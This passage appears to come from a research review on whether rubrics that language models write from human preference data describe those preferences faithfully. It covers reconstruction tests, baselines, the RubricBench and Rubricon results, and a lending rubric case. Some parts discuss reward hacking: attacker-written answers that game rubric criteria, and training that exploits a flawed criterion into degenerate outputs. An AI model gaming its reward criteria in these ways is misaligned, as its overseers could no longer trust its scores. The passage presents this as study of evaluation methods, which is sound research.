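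The team calls safety training a primary driver of the gap on safety topics. When it trained its own 8B model without safety data, faithfulness on those topics improved by 7.5 points after DPO. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, so most of it must come from something else. Changing the preference pairs so that faithful summaries counted as the better answers had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7. Telling models to be faithful helped most of the fifteen but made five worse.

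The documents were artificial and unusually assertive. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, models almost never reversed a claim, though they often softened it. The team leaves open whether the effect extends to collections of documents.

If it does, a proposer would be least reliable when the data contradict what it was trained to treat as a good answer. Suppose users of the chat assistant preferred flattering answers. A proposer trained to avoid flattery might call those answers "supportive" or leave the pattern out. The checker could be affected too. Zahraei and colleagues asked 19 open models whether a document implied a claim, which is much like a checker's task, and found an average gap of 33 points on safety topics. A proposer and a checker with similar training could therefore both miss such a pattern.

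The paired design allows a test for this. The company could show a proposer the same preference pairs twice, swapping the preferred and rejected labels the second time. Every difference then reverses, so the claims should too. If the proposer describes preferred answers as more honest under one labelling, but never as less honest under the other, its own bias has probably affected the description. The company would need to run each version several times to rule out chance.

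### What summaries of life stories leave out

Swapping labels can't reveal a subject that a model avoids in both versions. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian et al., 2026) found such omissions in summaries of 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The team used three small open models because privacy rules limited it to models it could run itself. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and repeatedly found that the summaries left out or played down painful events. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. The team suggests that safety training may be responsible, but didn't test this.

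The team also compared how the summaries changed tone and themes for different groups, and called the result a "positionality portrait" of each model. In one experiment, it gave a model the same transcript with and without a sentence stating the speaker's race and gender. When the prompt identified a speaker as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. Because the transcript was unchanged, the difference must have come from the model. Many of the shifts were small, and larger models may behave differently.

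A summary can omit abuse and still contain only true sentences, so entailment and atomic-fact metrics would pass it. A description of preference data could leave out violent or sexual content, even if that content strongly affected which answers people chose. Counting how often a fixed list of sensitive topics appears in both collections would reveal the omission, provided the checker does not refuse to label them. Sparse autoencoders may also help, though the model that names their features could still use a euphemism.

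## Can the original preferences be rebuilt from the rubric alone?

A *reconstruction test* checks the whole rubric at once, whereas counting how many answers satisfy each claim checks one claim at a time. An evaluator hides the labels on a set of preference pairs, gives a checker the rubric and the two answers in each pair, and asks which answer people preferred. *Agreement* is the share of pairs in which the checker's choice matches the hidden label.

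If five sentences can restore most of a thousand votes, they seem to contain much of the information in those votes. The test also takes little work, because the labels already exist. However, the checker comes with its own general standard for good answers, so it would match people's choices on many pairs without any rubric. A high score therefore doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

### From votes to principles

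In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the principles. They want the constitution c, with at most n principles, that gives the highest value of

agreement(p, p_M(c))

Here p stands for the original preferences and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows c.

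Their method has five steps. First, a language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The second step groups similar principles by their embeddings, and the third keeps one random principle from each group. In the fourth step, a model applies every remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant. The last step drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that get more pairs wrong than right. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

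When the team picked principles at random instead of using the last two steps to test them, agreement on one dataset fell from 66% to 41%. Evidently, many principles that plausibly explain one pair fail to explain the others.

The team used four kinds of data. It built synthetic datasets of 30 pairs from known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs", and the method often recovered something close to those rules. It also used AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs, each labeled by four people. The other two were votes by individual users of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and by groups of participants in PRISM.

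On AlpacaEval's real labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them. The team then reversed all the labels, so that the rejected answers counted as preferred, and tested the principles on pairs the method hadn't used.

| Test pairs (labels reversed) | GPT-4o, no principles | GPT-4o with principles | GPT-4o, no principles, choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
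| 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

The last column follows from the first result, since reversing the choices of a model that matches 27% of the labels makes it match the other 73%. The instruction "choose the answer you would normally reject" could therefore restore more labels than the principles did, without describing the answers at all. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the principles can have a similar effect. A few principles that go against the model's usual choices may bring out an "opposite persona", which also reverses its choices on pairs that the principles don't cover. So the rise from 27% to 66% shows that the principles changed the model's choices, but it isn't good evidence that each principle describes the data.

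### A filter with no comparison

OpenRubrics uses a reconstruction test to decide which rubrics to keep. A model sees which answer people preferred in each pair of answers to a prompt, then writes a rubric for that prompt. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the same pairs. Liu and colleagues keep the rubric if the model picks the preferred answer in at least half of the pairs, and they discard any pairs it gets wrong.

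This filter removes some rubrics that point the wrong way, but it doesn't check what the model would have chosen without the rubric. If the model would have picked the preferred answer in 68% of single pairs anyway, about 68% of rubrics that don't affect its choices will pass. A prompt with four answers gives six pairs, and random guessing would get at least three right about 66% of the time if the pairs were independent.

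The filter also can't detect a rubric that fits only the pairs it came from. A criterion like "mentions the 1969 moon landing" could restore the label of one pair but be useless for judging any other answer to that prompt. Because the same model writes and applies the rubric, the filter can't detect wording that only that model applies as intended.

### How much does the rubric add?

Suppose the company with the chat assistant writes a new rubric with three criteria: "cites sources", "is thorough" and "is warm". On 1,000 held-out pairs, a checker with this rubric reproduces 74% of users' choices. The same checker reproduces 68% with no rubric and 70% with another dataset's rubric. It would therefore be misleading to report that the new rubric explains three-quarters of the data, since it adds only 6 percentage points over no rubric and 4 over the other dataset's rubric.

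The real rubric therefore adds six points, but only four of those depend on using this dataset's rubric. The other two might come from preferences both datasets share, or from the checker comparing answers more carefully when it has any list of criteria.

Whether 74% is a good result depends on what was achievable and which baseline it is compared with. If a reward model trained on the company's data reaches 78%, the rubric captures 24 of the 28 points available above guessing, or 86%. It captures 6 of the 10 points available above the checker's score without a rubric (60%), and 4 of the 8 available above the score with the other dataset's rubric (50%).

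Sampling error matters too. If the two rubrics produce different choices on 120 of the 1,000 pairs, and the real rubric is right on 80 of those, its four-point lead has a margin of error of about two points. With only 65 test pairs and the same rates, the margin would be more than eight points.

On real data, rubrics can add even less. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) used six methods to write rubrics for each of four public preference datasets. Five methods, including their own, used 1,000 preference pairs per dataset, while the sixth, AgentEval, used only a description of the task. The team then measured each rubric's agreement with the labels on 3,000 other pairs per dataset. The table shows averages over the four datasets for some of the rubrics, including two versions of the team's own.

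| Rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.2% | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| PReMISE, repaired | 68.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.4% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| AutoRule | 68.4% | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.1% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| AgentEval | 67.1% | 70.2% | 66.1% |

None of these rubrics beats using no rubric by more than 0.8 points, about the margin of error of each average. AgentEval's criteria, which don't draw on any preferences, do nearly as well as the others.

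The agreement figures therefore can't confirm that the rubrics are right. The rubrics could still be accurate, because developers train models on preferences much like these, so an accurate description of them may give a checker no new information. A reconstruction test is most informative when people's preferences differ from the checker's, as in a dataset whose users dislike long answers or prefer flattery.

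### Different rubrics, similar scores

Auto-Rubric is the clearest example of a rubric with a good score and little to do with it. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, its 20 criteria were so narrow that on average only 0.6 of them applied to a given prompt. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with 81.9% of the labels when it had this rubric and 82.0% when it had none. (UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, which may help to explain why another model agrees with so many.)

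Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can restore the same labels equally well, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval's real labels, the method produced principles that favoured verbose or redundant answers, but one constitution from the same dataset included a principle favouring concise answers. A developer who ran the method only once could have ended up with a constitution that favoured verbosity or one that favoured concision.

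Length is an especially common stand-in for other qualities. The team tested the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 Chatbot Arena votes. It applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the vote in 57% of them. Few voters can have wanted answers that were too long, but they may have wanted more detail, which came with length. The team still considers such a result a useful warning, because a reward model trained on these votes could make the same mistake in a form nobody can read.

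Findeis and colleagues caution against treating a constitution with no harmful principles as evidence that the data contains no harmful patterns. A harmful pattern may be missing from the constitution because the method never proposed it or because another principle reproduces the same labels.

### Predicting without a checker's opinion

WIMHF, the sparse-autoencoder method for preference pairs, avoids one of these problems. It predicts labels with a regression on its features. The regression contains no information about what makes a good answer before it is fitted, so random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, is a fair baseline. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF's AUC with that of a reward model they trained on the same data. The last column shows WIMHF's gain over 0.5 divided by the reward model's gain.

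| Dataset | WIMHF | Reward model | Share of available signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

Results vary widely around the average. On LMArena, a few features per pair predict votes almost as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and safety, they miss most of the signal. About 70% of that gap already exists in the embeddings WIMHF starts from, which reach only 0.647, so better feature names wouldn't close it.

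These figures also don't come from the rubric alone, because the regression uses the features' scores instead of their written descriptions. Someone with only the descriptions would probably restore fewer labels. Finding out how many would require having a checker apply each description to every pair, then running the regression on the checker's verdicts.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 random pairs, the researchers used a judge model to check whether the explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. The judge found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

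A third of explanations thus match by luck, perhaps because many of them are as general as "it was more helpful". If lucky matches are equally common among the explanations that the features don't really capture, the share r with a real match satisfies

0.604 = r + (1 − r) × 0.333

which gives r ≈ 0.41. The result is still encouraging, since explanations are often brief and people aren't very good at knowing why they chose something. But it shows only that the features capture differences people mention, which may not be the ones that decided their votes.

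### Controls for each explanation

The company can test the other explanations for its 74% by changing what it gives the checker. These are invented results for the same 1,000 pairs.

| What the checker receives | Agreement |
|---|---|
| no rubric | 68% |
| rubric from another dataset | 70% |
| real rubric | 74% |
| real rubric with every criterion reversed | 55% |
| real rubric without "cites sources" | 72% |
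| real rubric without "is thorough" | 70% |
| real rubric without "is warm" | 74% |
| "if the answers seem equally good, choose the longer one" | 73% |

Reversing every criterion in the rubric lowers agreement from about 68% to 55%, so the checker is using the rubric's text. Reversing the criteria one at a time as well is safer because of the "opposite persona" effect.

Comparing a rubric with one from another dataset is a fair test only if the two datasets are similar enough. Findeis and colleagues found that principles from harmlessness data transferred poorly to helpfulness data, but those two goals partly conflict, so this was an easy test to pass. They also wrote principles for two groups of PRISM participants, and each group's principles fitted its own votes best. However, every preferred answer in the first group's data came from Mistral-7B, and every rejected answer in the second's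 came from Llama-2-7B. The principles could therefore reproduce the labels by describing one model's style, even if they didn't capture why the group liked or disliked its answers.

A quicker check is to measure how often the criteria apply to other datasets. Roy and colleagues found that 63% of the criteria Inverse Constitutional AI produced from UltraFeedback applied to an average prompt in that dataset, but 68% applied to an average prompt in a different one. Such general criteria describe little of what is distinctive about UltraFeedback.

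Deleting "is warm" from the rubric does not lower the 74% score, so that score is no evidence that users prefer warm answers. This test can mislead when criteria overlap. If the rubric contained both "cites sources" and "includes references", deleting either one might change nothing, although deleting both would. The company should also test each criterion on its own.

The one-line rule about length, a simple stand-in for the rubric, scores 73%, which suggests that "is thorough" mostly works by favouring longer answers. Splitting the pairs by whether users preferred the longer answer can confirm this. Suppose the real rubric raises agreement from 75% to 90% on the 600 pairs where they did, but lowers it from 57.5% to 50% on the other 400. Overall agreement would still rise by six points, despite the loss on those 400 pairs.

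The test pairs must be ones the rubric's author never saw. Findeis and colleagues used such pairs for AlpacaEval, but the two Chatbot Arena users had cast only 9 and 12 votes, so the team tested each user's personal constitution on the same votes used to write it. The team aimed to explain those votes. But if 100 candidate principles were no better than coin flips, about nine of them would still match at least seven of nine votes, so the constitutions may not predict either user's next vote.

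With the labels reversed, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when given the principles that had worked for GPT-4o. Two Claude 3 models did better, though not as well as GPT-4o. A rubric that works with only one model as the checker may depend on how that model interprets it.

It also helps if the checker doesn't make the overall choice. Roy and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score every answer on each criterion separately, then used a regression to set the weights. On UltraFeedback, the first version of their rubric predicted 80% of labels this way, compared with 73% when the model read the whole rubric and chose an answer. The criteria evidently contained useful information, but it wasn't clear from the text which of them mattered, or in which direction. AgentEval's four general criteria also reached 80% with this method, so it still needs a generic rubric for comparison.

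### What agreement leaves out

The first PReMISE rubric did badly because the team had selected criteria partly by how often they distinguished the two answers in a pair. The answers in many pairs may differ in brevity, for example, even though the shorter one is preferred only about half the time. The revised method keeps only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. On UltraFeedback, this change raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement from 73.4% to 82.7%, which is 0.7 points above its result with no rubric.

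Besides agreement, Roy and colleagues check whether each criterion describes a single observable behaviour, whether different judges give similar scores, and how easily an answer can earn a high score without deserving it. To test the last of these, an attacker model writes 500 answers per criterion, each designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The *verified fool rate* is the share of these answers that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations. In a small comparison, human raters agreed with the confirming model on 16 of the 22 answers it flagged as violations.

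No method was best on every measure. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate of the original rubrics, about 30%, partly because its criteria apply to so few prompts that they are hard to exploit. The team also rewrote criteria from its first rubric to close loopholes, for example by adding that headings without useful content earn no credit. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but average agreement with the labels barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%. Measuring reconstruction alone would therefore have missed the improvement.

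### Letting people correct the description

People can also judge whether a model's description of their choices is right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who chose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten named dimensions for each topic, such as emotional depth for films. The team then inferred each person's preferences along these dimensions from 20 choices.

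For people who only made choices, the named dimensions predicted left-out choices better than ten random directions in the same embedding space, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This comparison resembles the one with the swapped rubric, because both sets are the same size and only one is relevant. Language models' answers may be harder to describe this way. In a separate analysis, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

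After each choice, other participants saw some of the model's inferences in words and could correct them. One group could keep or remove an inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. For dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and changing their strength improved it by a further 2.3. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences had no detectable benefit (−0.7 points).

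Yet the people who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to the unedited one. A description can therefore feel more accurate to the person it describes without predicting their choices any better. Wojtowicz and colleagues can't tell which is closer to what people really want, because 20 quick choices may be a poor record of someone's taste in films. If the aim is to describe the choices in a dataset, though, approval from the people who made them can't replace a test on choices the model hasn't seen.

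## How do fluent rubrics misstate what people prefer?

Many rubrics that models write from preference data do little to improve a checker's choices. This may be because there is little room for improvement or because the rubrics are poor. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same judge a rubric it had written itself and one that people had written. The human rubrics raised accuracy much more, so better rubrics are possible.

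### The gap between model and human rubrics

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one people preferred. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing benchmarks and kept those that were hard in at least one of three ways. The request might combine several requirements, some of them unstated. The rejected answer might look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Or a plausible conclusion might hide faulty reasoning.

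Expert annotators wrote the human rubrics from the request alone, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to a particular answer. A rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six, and each tests one requirement. Two annotators worked separately on each request, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. The rubrics also include requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

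Each judge then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
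| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between the last two columns ranges from 22 to 28 points across the judges, and is 27 points for DeepSeek. Within the table, the gap hardly shrinks as the judges improve, though today's best models are newer than all of these.

More computation didn't help either. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per request instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and repeated revision also lowered it. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 58.6% whatever the team tried, but it reached 75.4% with only two questions drawn at random from each human rubric.

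The team gave 100 of the pairs to two experienced annotators to check whether the judges were just bad at applying rubrics. The annotators picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. So the rubrics are mostly at fault. The 61% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the annotators may have done barely better than guessing. But nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the bad rubrics swayed people from their own opinions.

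### What do the model rubrics get wrong?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, using two measures:

recall = human criteria that the model's rubric matches / all human criteria

hallucination rate = model criteria that match no human criterion / all model criteria

Across five ways of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54%, and the hallucination rate ranged from 54% to 76%. The prompts based on OpenRubrics, for instance, produced 15.4 criteria on average, recovered 47.5% of the human criteria, and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

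The hallucination rate sounds worse than it is, though the low recall is harder to discount. If a person wrote five criteria and a model wrote those five plus ten reasonable extras, the hallucination rate would still be 67%. The matching is also strict, so a criterion that is broader than its human counterpart counts as hallucinated. The team also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the criteria, which probably gives a better idea of how much the models made up. It rated 17.9% of model-written criteria as irrelevant or invented, compared with 10.1% of human ones.

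Both the models and the people worked from the request alone, so none of these rubrics describes a dataset. The 27-point gap measures how well models guess what a good answer needs, not how well they summarise votes. A proposer that reads preference pairs has evidence that could correct a bad guess, so the gap applies to it only to the extent that it relies on general assumptions about good answers instead of that evidence.

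The choice of pairs also favours the human rubrics. The team sought out pairs in which the longer or better-looking answer lost, but not pairs in which it won, so the benchmark under-represents votes that people cast for length or looks. A careful person's idea of a good answer would probably match the labels less well on raw votes, like those in the invented chat-assistant data, where users chose the longer answer 60% of the time.

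### When a rubric is worse than none

All seven judges did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than with none, but other tests have found the opposite. Chen and colleagues' survey cites *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark called JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Shen, Qiu and colleagues used 350 JudgeBench pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a second benchmark, PPE, with 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

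| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| written from the prompt | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| refined by the team's method | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

The PPE results matter more here because they concern people's preferences. The simplest rubrics also lowered scores there, by 10 to 12 points. Showing the rubric writer eight sample answers recovered most of the loss, but only one of the four results in that row beats using no rubric.

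An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the criteria favoured the wrong answers, but vague criteria could also explain it. The judge adds up yes-or-no verdicts and prefers an answer only if its total is higher, so two answers that meet the same vague criteria will tie. If ties count as errors, vagueness alone can push accuracy below 50%. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that broad criteria led to many ties because good and bad answers both met them. On RubricBench, the judge has to name a winner, so ties can't lower its accuracy in this way, and its accuracy has less room to fall because the pairs are difficult.

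### Do rubrics agree with each other, or with experts?

If a rubric reflected the task more than the model that wrote it, different models should produce similar rubrics. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, a test in which models write their own evaluation criteria and then apply them. The criteria were readable and suited to the task, and each model applied its own reliably, although scoring was less reliable on factual tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the rubrics differed considerably between models. The fact that one model keeps producing the same rubric is therefore not much evidence that the rubric is right.

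In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison, between generated rubrics and experts' rubrics. They ranked the same eight answers to each task with each rubric, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table shows the average correlations for 1,704 medical tasks and 656 tasks in law and finance.

| Method | Medicine | Law and finance |
|---|---|---|
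| OpenRubrics | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| QSRG, a model trained to write rubrics | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| a coding agent, free to choose its own procedure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| the method of Shen and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Rubricon | 0.39 | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the two rubrics rank very roughly 63% of answer pairs in the same order. The comparison is slightly uneven because OpenRubrics and QSRG use smaller models and received only the prompt. The other three used GPT-5.1 and also received sample answers and some expert material, which in law and finance was an expert's step-by-step reasoning. The extra material may partly explain their higher scores in those two fields.

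*GenRubric* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on 700 requests in medicine, law, finance and research. The correlation was 0.29, and the model's rubrics put only 43.5% of answer pairs in the experts' order. Because the correlation is positive, many of the remaining pairs must have been ties.

Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. Tkachenko and colleagues left out a set of chemistry tasks because some of the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. In the medical data that Dhole and Agichtein used, physicians' answers earned only 37% of the available points under physician-written rubrics. Two physicians would surely write somewhat different rubrics, so some of the shortfall in these correlations reflects disagreement among experts.

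### Five ways for a rubric to go wrong

A rubric can test for a surface feature instead of the real requirement. One RubricBench user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The model-written rubric tested the arithmetic but not whether the calculation was justified, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the missing rate failed. In preference data, length is often the surface feature that gets rewarded.

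Rubrics can easily omit requirements that nobody states. Another user requested a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric required sensory detail and dialogue, and so favored the answer that complied. Across the benchmark's safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones.

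A model can also invent a criterion. A third user wanted Java code to convert every SQL query into the format used by MongoDB, another database. The human rubric required the answer to say that covering all cases is unrealistic and to define the subset it supports. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and a particular design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. The model's rubric led the judge to reject the honest answer and accept a partial converter presented as complete.

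Sometimes a criterion has the right content but the wrong sign. Dhole and Agichtein show a rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Five criteria award a total of 17 points for good behaviour, such as recommending a transfer to a hospital. The other five were meant to penalise dangerous advice, but they describe its absence. One of them subtracts four points if the answer "does not downplay the urgency of complications". An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, so an ideal answer gets 17 − 17 = 0. An answer that recommends a transfer but also gives all the dangerous advice gets the full 17.

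If other rubrics contained the same mistake, that would help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under Qwen's rubrics but 0.366 under the physicians' own.

The fifth error is to turn a finding about some of the data into a rule for all of it. The best documented example comes from lending, where somebody derived a rubric from past data and got the data wrong.

### A rubric from 45,983 loans

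Pawelek, in *Distillation by Prompt*, describes a system in which a language model reads loan applicants' bank statements and scores each applicant from 0 to 10. The rubric was based on an analysis of 45,983 past loans, which found almost no correlation between whether a loan lost money and either bounced payments (−0.016) or negative balances (−0.019). The rubric therefore listed both, along with irregular income, as "NOT predictive (do not penalize)".

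But the analysis tested each factor separately. A factor with no overall correlation can still matter in combination with others, just as warmth looked irrelevant in the invented preference data even though it mattered in both types of prompt. The data on past loans also covered only applicants the lender had approved. The lender may have approved someone with many bounced payments because of other strengths, so the missing correlation is weak evidence about applicants in general.

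The rubric also included an instruction for the model to centre its scores on 6 or 7, because about 60% of loans had been profitable. That figure was correct for loans the lender had issued, but only 29.7% of applications become loans.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, followed these instructions literally. Sonnet 5 produced 24 reversed decisions, and 25% of them were justified, about what chance would give. After Pawelek limited the rules to what the analysis had shown, Sonnet 5 produced nine reversed decisions, 44% of them justified, and the number of its most severe warnings rose from 10 to 26. GLM-5.2 changed in the same way. The numbers are small, and Pawelek doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. Either could easily make this mistake, since "bounced payments don't predict losses" is a natural summary of a correlation near zero.

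### Why do readers miss these errors?

The wording of a criterion like "recommends a transfer" can show readers that it is sensible, but not whether it matches the data. Readers also tend to compare a rubric with their own idea of a good answer, and a model trained on people's preferences is likely to share that idea. Omissions are even harder to notice, because the remaining criteria can all be reasonable.

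Some evidence suggests that readers miss such errors. Dhole and Agichtein describe rubrics like the one with the wrong signs as "broadly safe and directionally correct". That fits the wording but not the points, and they don't mention the reversed signs. At the lender, the faulty rules went unnoticed for months. The model in use, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had not been applying them. Its scores centred on 2.95 instead of 6 or 7, and the company evaluated other models by how well they agreed with it. Pawelek found the problem only after comparing the scores with underwriters' decisions.

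Making a rubric sound like an expert's also doesn't help much. Dhole and Agichtein found that training Qwen3-14B on physicians' rubrics made its wording closer to the physicians' than showing it a few random examples did. But the scores from its rubrics were no closer to those from the physicians' rubrics (a correlation of 0.46 with training, against 0.47 with random examples).

None of this tests fluency directly. A direct test would give people true and false criteria, each in both polished and clumsy wording, and measure how often they accept the false ones.

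Automatic checks can catch some rubric errors. Chen and colleagues describe RIFT, a diagnostic scheme that sorts rubric failures into eight types. Its automatic signals matched experts' annotations with an F1 score of up to 0.86.

### Do refinement and retrieval help?

Rubrics improve when the writer has new information about the task. For each new medical question, Dhole and Agichtein retrieved physicians' rubrics for similar questions and showed them to the model as examples. The correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, and the share of physicians' criteria with no close match fell from 56% to 41%. The new rubrics were more repetitive, and the one for the woman in labour still has a criterion with the wrong sign, so an ideal answer loses 10 of 57 points.

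Shen and colleagues start from eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that repeat others or that favour answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one. On JudgeBench this increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. More criteria don't automatically help, as the team's formula for an idealised case shows:

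chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ))

Here m is the number of criteria, μ is how strongly each one favours the better answer, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. The last factor is the effective number of independent criteria, the same quantity as for a panel of judges. With ρ = 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to only 3.0. Shen and colleagues therefore give overlapping criteria less weight, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%. The result depends heavily on the sample answers, and accuracy fell to 60.3% when half of them came from a small Llama model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

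Rubricon adds a search for loopholes in the rubric. A model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might fail to penalize, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's faults, and the model turns those faults into new criteria. This step and a similar search for omissions produced most of the first round's improvement. After two rounds, the average correlation with expert rubrics across four benchmarks rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

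This is consistent with the finding that extra computation doesn't help, because Zhang and colleagues had models write and revise more rubrics without evidence of how real answers would score. The improvement is still modest. Tkachenko and colleagues also tested six methods on RubricBench's pairs, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores, and each method was right between 52% and 60% of the time.

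Both refinement methods detect reversed criteria by taking the share of strong-model answers that meet a criterion and subtracting the share of weak-model answers that do. This difference is the criterion's validity, V, with model strength used in place of people's choices. Shen and colleagues warn that model strength can fail as a substitute where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they advise switching the filter off in those cases. A developer who has preference pairs can compute V directly from the preferred and rejected answers.

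## What happens when a model is trained on an unfaithful description?

The validity of a claim, V, describes existing answers. Once the claim becomes a rubric criterion, training produces new answers that score well on it, and these can be unlike anything in the data. A criterion that is slightly wrong about the existing answers can therefore be badly wrong about the new ones.

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the company with the chat assistant rewards the shorter answers in each group, although its users chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The answers in its data have between 80 and 600 words, with an average of 300, and each round of training cuts the average by 5%. After 26 rounds the average is below 80 words. After 50 rounds it is

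300 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 23 words

On the existing pairs, this criterion picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, only ten points worse than chance. But no user voted on a 23-word answer, and someone who asked how a tax rule works would almost certainly reject one. The exact wording matters a lot, because "is shorter than the others" rewards every further cut, whereas "has fewer than 200 words" would stop rewarding cuts once an answer had 199 words.

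Even a true claim can cause this problem. "Preferred answers are longer" has a V of +0.20, but the data don't support answers of 5,000 words. "Preferred answers cite sources" is also true overall, but users don't want sources in casual and creative replies. Assuming the two answers in a pair are independent, users chose the one without sources in 91% of the casual pairs where only one answer had them. This exception barely affects the overall result because only about 11% of the existing replies to such requests cite sources, but after training, nearly all of them might.

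Movva and colleagues found a real pattern that could mislead a model in this way. In the Community Alignment data, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A model trained to avoid the subject could also leave it out when a user needs to know about it.

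### An early measurement

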